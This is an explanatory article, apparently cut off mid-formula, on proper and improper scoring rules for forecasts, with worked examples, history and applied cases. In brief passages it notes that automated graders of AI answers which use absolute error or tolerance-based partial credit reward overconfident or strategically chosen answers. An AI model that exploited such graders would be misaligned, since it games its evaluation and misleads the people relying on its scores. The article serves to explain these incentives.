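# Proper scoring rules and how other scores can be gamed in forecast evaluation and AI grading

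## What is a scoring rule, and when is it proper?

A scoring rule is a function that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Weather services use scoring rules to check their rain forecasts, forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants, and statisticians use them to fit models to data. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. The standard example is absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a better score under this rule by announcing 100%. Ranking forecasters by such a rule may place someone who exaggerates their confidence above an honest expert, and the same concern applies when a program grades an AI system's answers with a similar formula.

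### Forecasts and expected scores

The simplest case is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain at one weather station tomorrow. The forecaster states a probability $f$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The scoring rule $S(f,o)$ gives a number, which is a penalty if lower is better and a credit if higher is better. A minus sign turns one into the other, so the choice is only a convention, but it confuses readers because writers on the subject never settled on one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward to maximise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat it as a penalty to minimise, which they describe as more common in recent work.

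One outcome is poor evidence about one forecast. If the forecaster said 70% and the day stayed dry, 70% may still have been exactly the right thing to say. What matters for the forecaster's incentives is the score to expect before the weather arrives. Suppose the forecaster privately believes that the probability of rain is $p$ and reports $f$, which may or may not equal $p$. The expected score is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by that belief:

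$$\bar S(f,p) = p\,S(f,1) + (1-p)\,S(f,0).$$

With $S$ as a penalty, the rule is proper if

$$\bar S(p,p) \le \bar S(f,p) \quad \text{for every belief } p \text{ and every report } f.$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the forecaster believes, no other report has a better expected score than the belief itself. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score, so the two sides of the inequality are equal only when $f = p$. It is *improper* if, for some belief, another report has a better expected score. If the score is a credit, the inequality is reversed.

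The gap between proper and strictly proper is easy to see in a crude rule that pays one point when the forecast lies on the correct side of 50% and half a point for a forecast of exactly 50%. Someone who believes 70% expects 0.7 points from reporting 51%, and also from 70% or 99%. Nobody gains by misreporting under this rule, so it is proper, but it gives no reason to prefer the true number to a wild exaggeration of it. That is why most of the interest lies in strictly proper rules. (Usage varies here too. Noarov (2025) keeps the plain word "proper" for the strict version and calls the looser one "weakly proper".)

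The expectation in the definition uses the forecaster's own belief, so a proper rule gives a forecaster a reason to report that belief honestly even if it is badly wrong. The definition also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, and not about other goals such as finishing first in a contest.

### Four scores for a yes-or-no event

Most discussion of yes-or-no forecasts involves four formulas. The last column shows the result of each for a forecast of 70%.

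| Score | Kind | If the event happens | If it does not | Forecast of 70%: happens / does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | penalty | $(1-f)^2$ | $f^2$ | 0.09 / 0.49 |
| Log | credit | $\ln f$ | $\ln(1-f)$ | −0.36 / −1.20 |
| Spherical | credit | $f/\sqrt{f^2+(1-f)^2}$ | $(1-f)/\sqrt{f^2+(1-f)^2}$ | 0.92 / 0.39 |
| Linear | credit | $f$ | $1-f$ | 0.70 / 0.30 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, $(f-o)^2$. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is never above zero, and some authors flip its sign and treat it as a penalty. The spherical score is that same probability divided by the length of the vector $(f, 1-f)$. It gets its name because the division puts every forecast on a circle of radius one, or on a sphere when there are three possible outcomes. The linear score is just the probability given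 to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no events it equals one minus the absolute error $|f-o|$, so the two always rank forecasters the same way.

The Brier, log and spherical scores are strictly proper, but the linear score is improper, even though it looks like the least problematic of the four.

The three strictly proper scores differ considerably in how they treat a confident mistake. If a forecaster puts 1% on an event that then happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98, only slightly less than the penalty of 1 for a forecast of 0%. The log score is −4.6 at 1% but minus infinity at 0%, so a single 0% forecast for an event that happens permanently reduces the forecaster's average to minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open evaluates its users with the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the log score.

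### A belief of 70%

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain and considers four possible reports. For a report of 90%, the expected Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.25$, and the expected absolute error is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$. The other entries are calculated the same way, and both columns are penalties, so lower is better.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
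|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the Brier score the honest report comes out best, and an error of 20 points costs the same in either direction. A little algebra explains the pattern:

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$, here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the weather and does not depend on the report. The other term is the squared difference between the report and the belief, which is zero only when they are equal. This holds for any $p$, so the equation proves that the Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no events.

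Absolute error falls all the way down the column. Its expected value is a straight line in $f$, so the best report sits at an end of the scale, and for any belief above 50% that end is 100%. The forecaster in the example cuts the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30, more than a quarter, by claiming a certainty that the forecaster does not have. (The two columns agree in the bottom row because a report of 100% is off by either 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither.)

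### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

An honest forecast can still be a bad one. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgment, from quality, the match between forecasts and what happened, and from value, the benefit to people who act on the forecasts. Propriety concerns consistency. A small invented record will introduce the terms used to describe quality.

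Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. The base rate, the share of days on which the event happens, is 30%. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 60% for five of the days, three of which turn out wet, and 0% for the other five, which all stay dry. Cleo forecasts 90% for the same five days as Ben and 10% for the rest.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives the example that it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and similarly for every other probability the forecaster uses. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated on this record, but Cleo is not, because it rained on only 60% of the days when she forecast a 90% chance.

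Resolution is the degree to which the forecasts separate days that turn out wet from days that turn out dry. Ann has none because she gives every day the same forecast. Ben and Cleo have equal resolution because each sorted the days into a group where it rained 60% of the time and a group where it never rained. Both frequencies are 30 percentage points from the base rate.

The average Brier scores are 0.21 for Ann, 0.12 for Ben and 0.17 for Cleo, and they break down exactly into these components. Forecasting the base rate every day gives 0.21. Resolution, the average squared gap between the group frequencies and the base rate, lowers the score by $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for both Ben and Cleo. Miscalibration, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often it rained, raises the score. For Cleo that gap was 30 percentage points on half the days and 10 on the other half, which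 adds 0.05. Her overconfidence cancels more than half of her improvement from resolution, but she still beats Ann.

Ann's record shows why calibration alone is a weak test. She gives the same answer to every question, and anyone who knows the local climate could do as well. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, where sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness is similar to resolution but depends only on the forecasts. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between forecasts of 0% and 100% is as sharp as a forecaster can be, but has no resolution in the long run.

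A fourth forecaster, Dan, says 0% every day. If nothing else is known about a day, dry weather is the most likely outcome, so Dan is making the modal guess, which means giving the most likely answer without expressing any doubt. His Brier score is 0.30, the worst of the four. But his average absolute error is also 0.30, while Ann's is 0.42. Ann and Dan have the same information, and Dan does better on absolute error because he hides his uncertainty.

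### Where the idea came from

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where checking forecasts had been contentious for decades. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) described forecasters who had to choose between ignoring the official score and choosing forecasts to improve it, which was known as "hedging" or "playing the system". Hedging was tempting because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He doubted that this was possible in general, but thought it could be done when forecasts were expressed as probabilities.

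Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Saying 20% every time, as a forecaster with only past climate records might have done, would have scored 0.44. These figures are twice what the modern formula gives because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2.

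Brier claimed that a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself", and that one with no skill would do best to give the climatological probability instead of the most frequent outcome. He derived only that, among forecasters who give the same forecast every time, the one who states the observed frequency gets the best score. The algebra is the same as for propriety, except that the observed frequency replaces the forecaster's belief in the later definition.

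Brier also saw that calibration was not enough, and that the most useful forecasts were those near 0% or 100%, provided they were right. His colleagues could not yet make such forecasts reliably. In 85 forecasts that he tabulated, it rained on no more than half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or higher. He reported some early criticism of the score, and attributed part of it to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

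In a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, which became *Rational Decisions* (1952; 1992 reprint), the statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. Good came to the problem from the theory of rational choice and mentioned the score's connection with information theory.

John McCarthy stated the general requirement in 1956, using the example of a client who pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gives and the weather that follows. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the first problem was to get the weatherman to reveal "his actual subjective probabilities", which restricts the payment rules the client can use. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to do the right amount of work, running whatever experiments the client would have run at the same cost. The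 solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy also acknowledged in the letter that a colleague named Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper affecting the case of only two kinds of weather.

Who deserves credit for propriety depends on what counts as having the idea. Waghmare and Ziegel name McCarthy as the first to state it clearly. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back at least to Good, and think that Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968. Brier had the same aim before any of them and proposed a rule that meets it, but his three-page paper contains no general definition. The spherical score came from psychology in 1964.

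For Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, honest reports mattered for a more philosophical reason. Both held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which others can't observe directly. A strictly proper score offers one way around this problem, because a person who is paid under the rule and wants the highest expected payment will state their actual degree of belief. Savage's paper on eliciting probabilities this way appeared in December 1971, a few weeks after his death. It grew out of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti, according to *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a study of the paper's closing section, where Savage turned from the mathematics to practical matters.

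## Why does absolute error reward forecasts of 0% or 100%?

Under absolute error, the forecaster who believes 70% and gains by reporting 100% is no special case. Whatever the belief, some report of 0% or 100% does at least as well as the honest one, and a line of algebra shows why. With probability $p$ the event happens and the penalty is $1-f$. With probability $1-p$ it doesn't, and the penalty is $f$. The expected absolute error is therefore

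$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f = p + f(1-2p).$$

For a fixed belief $p$, the expected penalty is a straight line in the report $f$ with slope $1-2p$, so its lowest point is at one end unless the line is level. The best report is 100% if $p$ is above one half, because the line slopes downwards, and 0% if $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is exactly one half, every report has the same expected penalty of 0.50.

Raising a forecast from 70% to 71% lowers the absolute error by 0.01 if it rains and raises it by 0.01 if it stays dry. Anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not can therefore expect a lower error from going higher, and this holds at every step up to 100% because the two amounts stay equal. Under the Brier score, the amounts change with the forecast. Moving from 70% to 71% lowers the penalty by about 0.006 if it rains and raises it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. For someone who believes the chance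 of rain is 70%, these effects roughly cancel out on average, and any further increase raises the expected penalty.

The linear score is one minus the absolute error, so its expected value is one minus the expected absolute error, or $1-p+f(2p-1)$. The gap between any two forecasters is therefore the same size under both rules.

### How much exaggeration pays

An honest report, $f=p$, has an expected penalty of $2p(1-p)$. If the belief $p$ is above one half, a report of 100% has an expected penalty of $1-p$. Exaggerating therefore lowers the expected penalty by $(1-p)(2p-1)$.

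| Belief | Honest report | Report of 100% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.480 | 0.400 | 0.080 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 0.250 | **0.125** |
| 90% | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 99% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The gain is largest, at 0.125, when the belief is 75%. For beliefs below 50%, the best report is 0%, and the gain reaches the same maximum when the belief is 25%.

In relative terms, the extra penalty for honesty keeps growing as the forecaster's belief approaches 100%. An honest forecast of $p$ has an expected penalty $2p$ times that of a forecast of 100%, so the honest forecast's penalty is 20% higher at a belief of 60% and almost twice as high at 99%.

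One experiment suggests that people respond to this incentive. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, had 48 Princeton students watch a record of other people playing a simple game and forecast whether a player would choose green or red next. A third of the students were paid by the linear score, a third by a quadratic score equivalent to Brier's, and a third by the log score. Because the log score can fall to minus infinity, the experimenters limited all forecasts to between 10% and 90%. Under the linear score, 33.2% of forecasts were at one of those limits, compared with 19.6% under the quadratic score and 2.5% under the log score.

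Under the linear score, students' extreme forecasts were misleading. Players chose green 53% of the time when students gave it a 10% chance, but only 37% of the time when students gave it a 90% chance.

Still, the students exaggerated much less than the algebra predicts. A student who cared only about expected earnings should have forecast 0% or 100% for everything except a true toss-up, but two thirds of the forecasts fell between those limits. Nearly a fifth of the forecasts under the quadratic score were also at the limits, even though that rule gave no reason to exaggerate, so some of the overconfidence probably didn't come from the scoring rule. Inexperience may partly explain why the students exaggerated less than predicted. *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules* (Nelson and Bessler, 1989) found that people exploited an improper rule when they forecast over many periods, but that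 beginners could miss the best strategy at first. If so, a short trial of an improper score will understate the problem.

### How a constant guess beats an expert

A more serious problem is that absolute error can rank forecasters in the wrong order even when none of them is trying to game it. Suppose 100 events each have a 15% chance of happening and another 100 each have a 5% chance, and that 15 of the first group and 5 of the second occur. An expert knows which group each event belongs to and forecasts 15% or 5% accordingly. A second forecaster knows only the base rate and forecasts 10% for every event. A third forecasts 0% for every event.

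| Forecaster | Absolute error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: 15% or 5% | 0.175 | **0.0875** |
| Constant 10% | 0.180 | 0.0900 |
| Constant 0% | **0.100** | 0.1000 |

The Brier score ranks the expert first and the constant 0% forecast last, but absolute error ranks the constant 0% forecast first by a wide margin. On the 20 events that happen, the expert's total penalty is 17.5 and the constant forecast's is 20, so forecasting above 0% lowers the expert's penalty by only 2.5. On the 180 events that don't happen, the expert receives another 17.5 and the constant forecast receives no penalty.

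As the middle row shows, knowing which events are riskier improves the absolute error by 0.005 over stating the base rate, while forecasting 0% for every event improves it by 0.08. An expert who wanted the best score would therefore ignore that knowledge and always say 0%, and nobody could then tell the expert from someone who knew nothing.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Take any calibrated forecaster whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and one half, and sort the events into groups by the probability stated. In a group with forecast $f$, calibration means that a share $f$ of the events happen. Those events cost $1-f$ each and the others cost $f$ each, so the average penalty in the group is $2f(1-f)$. A constant 0% costs 1 for each event that happens and nothing for the rest, which averages $f$. The difference is

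$$2f(1-f) - f = f(1-2f),$$

and this is positive for every $f$ between 0 and one half. The constant guess wins in every group, so it wins overall.

If a share $q$ of events happen, a forecast of $f$ for each has an average absolute error of $q + f(1-2q)$. When $q$ is less than one half, any forecast above 0% therefore has a larger average error than 0%. Calibration matters here only because it keeps $q$ below one half for forecasts below 50%. A forecaster can beat a constant 0% only by picking out some events that happen more often than not. This is hard for rare events, since a skilled forecaster of bank failures could never have good reason to go above 50%.

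In the ten-day rain record, Ben's five forecasts of 60% helped him beat Dan's constant 0%, with an absolute error of 0.24 against Dan's 0.30. Ben could have lowered his error to 0.20 by saying 100% on those five days, but this would have worsened his Brier score from 0.12 to 0.20.

An improper score can misrank old forecasts even if the forecasters never saw the rule. In the example of the 200 events, the constant 0% could come from laziness or a broken program as well as from strategy. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, make the general argument that under an improper score, another forecast can rank above the correct one even if the outcomes follow the correct one. They think this is reason enough to insist on proper scores, whatever the forecasters' motives. The opposing view is that propriety is about incentives, so it doesn't matter for such forecasts. Yates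 (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a paper on measuring how well forecasts match events, wrote along these lines that a rule need not be proper to assess a collection of forecasts.

The reply does work in one setting, when all the forecasters are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's average absolute error is exactly twice their Brier score, as in the expert's row of the table, so absolute error ranks these forecasters correctly. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) credits a similar observation to the statistician Matthew Parry. For any given probability, an honest forecaster's expected score is the same under both rules when the Brier score is on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. But the evaluator would have to know already that the forecasters are calibrated, which is usually one of the things the evaluation is meant to find out.

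### More than two outcomes

When an event has several possible outcomes, the linear score is still the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The absolute error, added up over all the outcomes, is 2 minus twice that probability, so the two rules remain equivalent. *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels* (2023) contains a short proof of what the best report is. If the forecaster believes outcome $j$ has probability $p_j$ and reports $f_j$, the expected linear score is

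$$\sum_j f_j\,p_j.$$

Because the reports add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the beliefs, with the reports as the weights. The average can't exceed the largest belief, and it reaches that value when all the weight is on the most likely outcome. The best report is therefore 100% for that outcome and 0% for the others.

Suppose a forecaster believes three candidates have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%. Reporting those chances honestly gives an expected linear score of $0.4^2+0.35^2+0.25^2 = 0.345$, while reporting 100% for the leading candidate raises it to 0.40. The forecaster therefore does better by claiming certainty about a candidate who will probably lose, whereas for yes-or-no events the exaggerated outcome is at least more likely than not. With ten candidates of nearly equal strength, the candidate reported at 100% might have only an 11% chance of winning.

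The same thing happens with forecasts for a continuous quantity such as air pressure. Such a forecast is a curve over the possible values, and the linear score, which Bröcker and Smith call the "Naive Linear Score", is the height of the curve at the value that occurs. They show that a forecaster can expect a better score from reporting a narrow spike at a high point of their own curve than from reporting the curve itself.

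Gneiting and Raftery found a strong example of this in 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast started from five runs of a weather model, and the usual error was about one and a half times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested. They multiplied that spread by various factors to find which gave the best average score with each scoring rule. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.6 and 2.4, correctly indicating that the forecasts were too narrow. The linear score was best at 0.05, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts about twenty times narrower.

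Bröcker and Smith also describe how to repair the score by adding a penalty for concentrating the forecast. For discrete outcomes, the repaired score is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the race with three candidates, the honest report now has an expected score of 0.345, and the modal guess has an expected score of −0.2. The repaired score is the Brier score with its sign changed and a constant added.

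### Exaggerating on the forecaster's behalf

Brehmer and Gneiting repair improper rules in a different way, which they call "properization". The evaluator treats the forecaster's report as their belief, finds the report with the best expected score under that belief, and scores that report instead. Under absolute error, a report of 70% is scored as 100% and a report of 20% as 0%.

This always produces a proper rule, provided that every belief has a best response. The evaluator always applies the original rule to a substitute for the forecaster's report. An honest forecaster gets the substitute with the best expected score, so a dishonest one can't do better.

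For absolute error, the result is a penalty of 0 if the forecast was on the correct side of 50% and 1 if it was on the wrong side (Brehmer and Gneiting round a forecast of exactly 50% up). This is the right-or-wrong score. Its average is the misclassification rate, which they describe as the most popular performance measure for yes-or-no classification. The same conversion turns the linear score for several outcomes into a credit of 1 if the outcome the forecast rated most likely happens and 0 otherwise.

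The right-or-wrong score is proper but not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. In the example with 200 events, the expert and the constant 0% forecast both get 0.10. Properization has removed the reversed ranking, but the expert still gets no credit for knowing which events were riskier. Properization is impossible for linear scores of continuous quantities because a narrower spike always scores better, so there is no best response for the evaluator to substitute.

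The best report under absolute error depends only on which side of 50% the true probability falls, which is useful when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose a random share $\omega$ of a classifier's training examples have the wrong yes-or-no label. An event with true probability $p$ then appears in the data with frequency $p+\omega(1-2p)$, and the slope of the absolute-error line becomes $(1-2p)(1-2\omega)$. The line is flatter, but its slope keeps the same sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so the best report doesn't change. With 20% of labels wrong, a true 70% appears as 62%. Training on the Brier score would push the model toward 62%, while training on absolute error would still push it toward 100%, as with clean data.

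In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) proved that no training penalty with this kind of robustness is strictly proper. They also showed that strictly proper penalties keep the most likely answer unchanged under the same random errors, so in theory absolute error has no advantage in accuracy. Neither kind of penalty guarantees calibrated probabilities, and in their experiments models trained with robust penalties could still fit the wrong labels.

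### Is it worth it for a number people understand?

The simplest argument for absolute error is that it is easy to interpret. Wilson (2008) listed linear scores as improper in a conference talk for meteorologists, *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, but called them "appealing in their simplicity in practice". An absolute error of 0.175 means that the forecasts were, on average, 17.5 percentage points away from what happened. A Brier score of 0.0875 is in squared units, which few people find intuitive.

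The expert with an absolute error of 0.175 stated exactly the right probability for every event. Most readers who hear that the forecasts were "off by 17.5 points" will wrongly assume that the probabilities could have been more accurate. Without learning more about the events, the expert could have lowered the error only by exaggerating the forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

Such a reader wants to know the distance between the forecast and the correct probability, which nobody can observe. This hardly matters for squared distance, because the rest of the expected Brier score is the same for all forecasters, so differences in Brier scores estimate differences in squared distance. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that no score calculated from outcomes, including absolute error, does the same for the plain distance $|f-p|$.

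A more careful defence interprets absolute error in terms of decisions. Suppose people take an umbrella whenever the forecast is above some threshold, and they pick that threshold at random between 0% and 100%. If the forecast is $f$, they take an umbrella with probability $f$ and make the wrong choice with probability $|f-o|$. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, prove a version of this that allows one mistake to be worse than the other. They find that the Brier score instead measures the average loss of people who set the threshold according to how bad each mistake is for them, so that someone who minds getting wet nine times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing takes one whenever the forecast is above 10%.

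That gives absolute error a real but odd interpretation, since it describes users who ignore their own costs. These users gain from exaggerated forecasts because the random threshold can't affect their decision when the forecast is 0% or 100%. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue more broadly that improper scores have a role when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated. But the result they single out as most remarkable supports a different measure, which is how well a model ranks cases from less to more likely.

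An evaluator who just wants a score on the same scale as the probabilities can simply average the Brier scores and then take the square root. For the 200 events, this gives 0.296 for the expert and 0.316 for the constant 0% forecast. The expert stays ahead because taking the square root of the averages doesn't change their order. The averaging has to come first because the square root of a single squared error is the absolute error. Averaging those roots gives 0.175 for the expert and 0.10 for the constant forecast, which puts the constant forecast ahead again.

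## What do absolute error and partial credit reward when the answer is a number?

A forecast of a quantity, such as tomorrow's sales or next month's deaths in a war, is often a single number, which statisticians call a point forecast. The forecaster usually believes that several values are possible, each with its own probability. A single number can report only one feature of that belief, and which feature gives the best expected score depends on how the forecast is scored.

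Suppose a shop manager thinks a product has a 60% chance of selling no units tomorrow, a 20% chance of selling 5 and a 20% chance of selling 20. The mean, the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, is 5. The median, the value in the middle of the distribution, is 0 because more than half of the probability is there. The mode, the most likely value, is also 0.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Chance of an exact hit |
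|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | 85 | **60%** |
| 5 | 6 | **60** | 20% |
| 20 | 15 | 285 | 20% |

Absolute error favours a forecast of 0 over the manager's true mean of 5 units. Raising a forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome at or below it, by the same amount. Raising it therefore reduces the expected error only while more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast is the median. How far the higher outcomes lie above the median doesn't affect it. If the 20 in the example were 2,000, the median would still be 0 but the mean would be 401.

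A forecaster minimises expected squared error by reporting the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome, here 60, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so a forecast of 0 adds 25.

A yes-or-no event is a special case where the outcome is 1 or 0, such as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The mean is then the probability of rain, while the median is 0 or 1, so the Brier score rewards reporting the true probability and absolute error rewards claiming certainty.

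Giving credit only for exact hits rewards forecasting the mode. Some automated graders of AI answers give credit for any answer within a set distance of the correct one, which rewards forecasting the number that has the most probability within that distance of it. If the manager gets full marks for being within 3 units, the best forecasts are those between 2 and 3. They are close enough to both 0 and 5 to earn full marks 80% of the time, even though the manager is sure that the shop won't sell 2 or 3 units.

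Percentage error is the absolute error divided by the outcome, so it is undefined when the outcome is 0. It pulls forecasts below the median because a positive forecast that is too low is always off by less than 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. If an order has a 40% chance of being for 10 units and a 60% chance of being for 40, the median is 40. Forecasting 40 has an expected error of 120%, because the error is 300% when the order is for 10. Forecasting 10 has an expected error of only 45%.

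### A pessimist who beats a statistician

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of an asset's value to show what happens when forecasters and evaluators have different features in mind. The value swings widely around a long-run average of 1. A statistician knows the asset's exact volatility each day and forecasts that day's true mean. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The last row of the table is for someone who knows as much as the statistician but gives the best report for each score.

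| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (as a multiple of the outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Best report for each score | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and has a percentage error about eighteen times smaller. (The optimist wins on a fourth score, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome.)

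The last row shows that absolute error can reward knowledge of the asset, provided that the forecaster knows which score to expect. The median on each day is 0.455 times the mean, and a statistician who reported it would beat the pessimist comfortably. Percentage error is worse, because the best report is as close to zero as possible, here 0.0000000001 every day, and choosing it takes no knowledge of the asset.

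Gneiting concluded that an evaluator should either announce the score in advance or name the feature to report, and then use a score that suits that feature. A score $S(x,y)$ for a forecast $x$ and outcome $y$, with lower values better, is *consistent* for a feature $T$ if

$$E_F\,S(T(F),Y) \le E_F\,S(x,Y)$$

for every belief $F$ and every report $x$. Here $T(F)$ is the value of the feature under that belief, and $E_F$ is the average over outcomes $Y$ weighted by it. The score is strictly consistent if every other report does worse. This is the same idea as propriety, with one feature in place of the whole belief. Any consistent score also yields a proper scoring rule for whole distributions: the evaluator works out the feature from the stated distribution and scores that. Such a rule is generally not strictly proper. Under absolute error, for example, all distributions with the same median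 would get the same score.

In practice, forecasters often have to give their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting compiled, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error, and no more than 10% used squared error.

### Features that no score can reward

A feature is *elicitable* if some score is strictly consistent for it. The mean and the median are elicitable, but the variance is not. If the same report is best under two different beliefs, it is also best under a 50-50 mix of them, because the expected score under the mix is the average of the two expected scores. An outcome sure to be 0 and an outcome sure to be 10 both have variance 0, but a coin toss between them has variance 25. No score can therefore make the variance the best report in all three cases. Gneiting proved that a popular measure of financial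 risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, is not elicitable either.

The mode passes this test, but no score reliably rewards reporting it when the quantity is continuous. Claudio Heinrich proved this in 2014, settling a question Gneiting had left open. Intuitively, a distribution can have a very tall peak so narrow that it contains almost no probability. However many outcomes an evaluator has seen, there may be a peak that none of them came near.

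That argument relies on rather strange distributions, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved the same result for smooth curves with a single peak. If a curve is almost flat over an interval, with a slight peak at point A, a score that is strictly consistent for the mode must favour A over another point B in the interval. If the slight peak is at B instead, the score must favour B. As both curves get flatter, they approach the same flat distribution, under which A and B must have equal expected scores. This holds for every interval containing both points, so A and B must get the same score for almost every outcome outside the gap between them. A further step covers outcomes inside the gap. The score therefore barely depends on the forecast, so it can't reward one forecast over another.

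Asking for other features and calculating the mode from them doesn't help. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that, under a technical condition, no finite list of features is enough. This problem doesn't arise for whole numbers such as daily sales, where credit for exactly correct answers is strictly consistent for the mode. For a continuous quantity, the evaluator has to choose a tolerance, and that choice can change the best answer.

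### Shops where most products don't sell today

The differences between these features matter most when the outcome is usually zero. Large retailers forecast daily sales of each product in each shop, and many of those products sell less than one unit a day. In a talk to data scientists, *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa (2016) gave examples with average daily sales of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units. He assumed a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. A forecast of 0 had the lowest expected absolute error in all three cases.

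Suppose a product sells an average of 0.6 units a day and has about a 55% chance of selling none, so its median daily sales are 0. Always forecasting 0 gives an expected absolute error of 0.60, while forecasting the true mean gives 0.66. A shop with 1,000 such products would sell about 600 units a day, but the forecasts with the lowest expected absolute error would add up to 0.

In *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, Kolassa (2016) called absolute error and two popular variants "inherently unsuitable for count data". The variants only divide the absolute error by a scaling factor, so the best forecast stays the same. He advised anyone who has to report such a measure to report the bias too, which is the average amount by which forecasts are too high or too low. The bias would show that a constant forecast of 0 is too low on average.

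Squared error solves only part of the problem. Kolassa compared two distributions of daily sales that both had a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, but the chance of selling more than three units was 0.08% under one and 2.6% under the other. That difference matters to someone deciding how much stock to keep, but neither the mean nor the median reflects it.

He also tested forecasts of whole distributions on 1,000 sales series from each of two European retailers. A Poisson model did badly because sales varied more than it allowed. The past distribution of sales for the same weekday did about as well as a more flexible statistical model that included price, trend and Christmas. All the methods underestimated the chance of high sales.

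### A conflict score that favoured predicting little or no change

The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS) ran a competition to forecast whether armed conflicts in Africa would escalate or subside. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes entries from 15 international teams. The teams forecast the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths, two to seven months ahead, with one added to each count because zero has no logarithm. They made real forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 and test forecasts for 2017 to 2019.

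The organisers used squared error but also wanted to reward forecasts that got the direction right. They introduced a new score, the Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation, or TADDA. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, the main version is

$$|x-y| + \text{penalty}.$$

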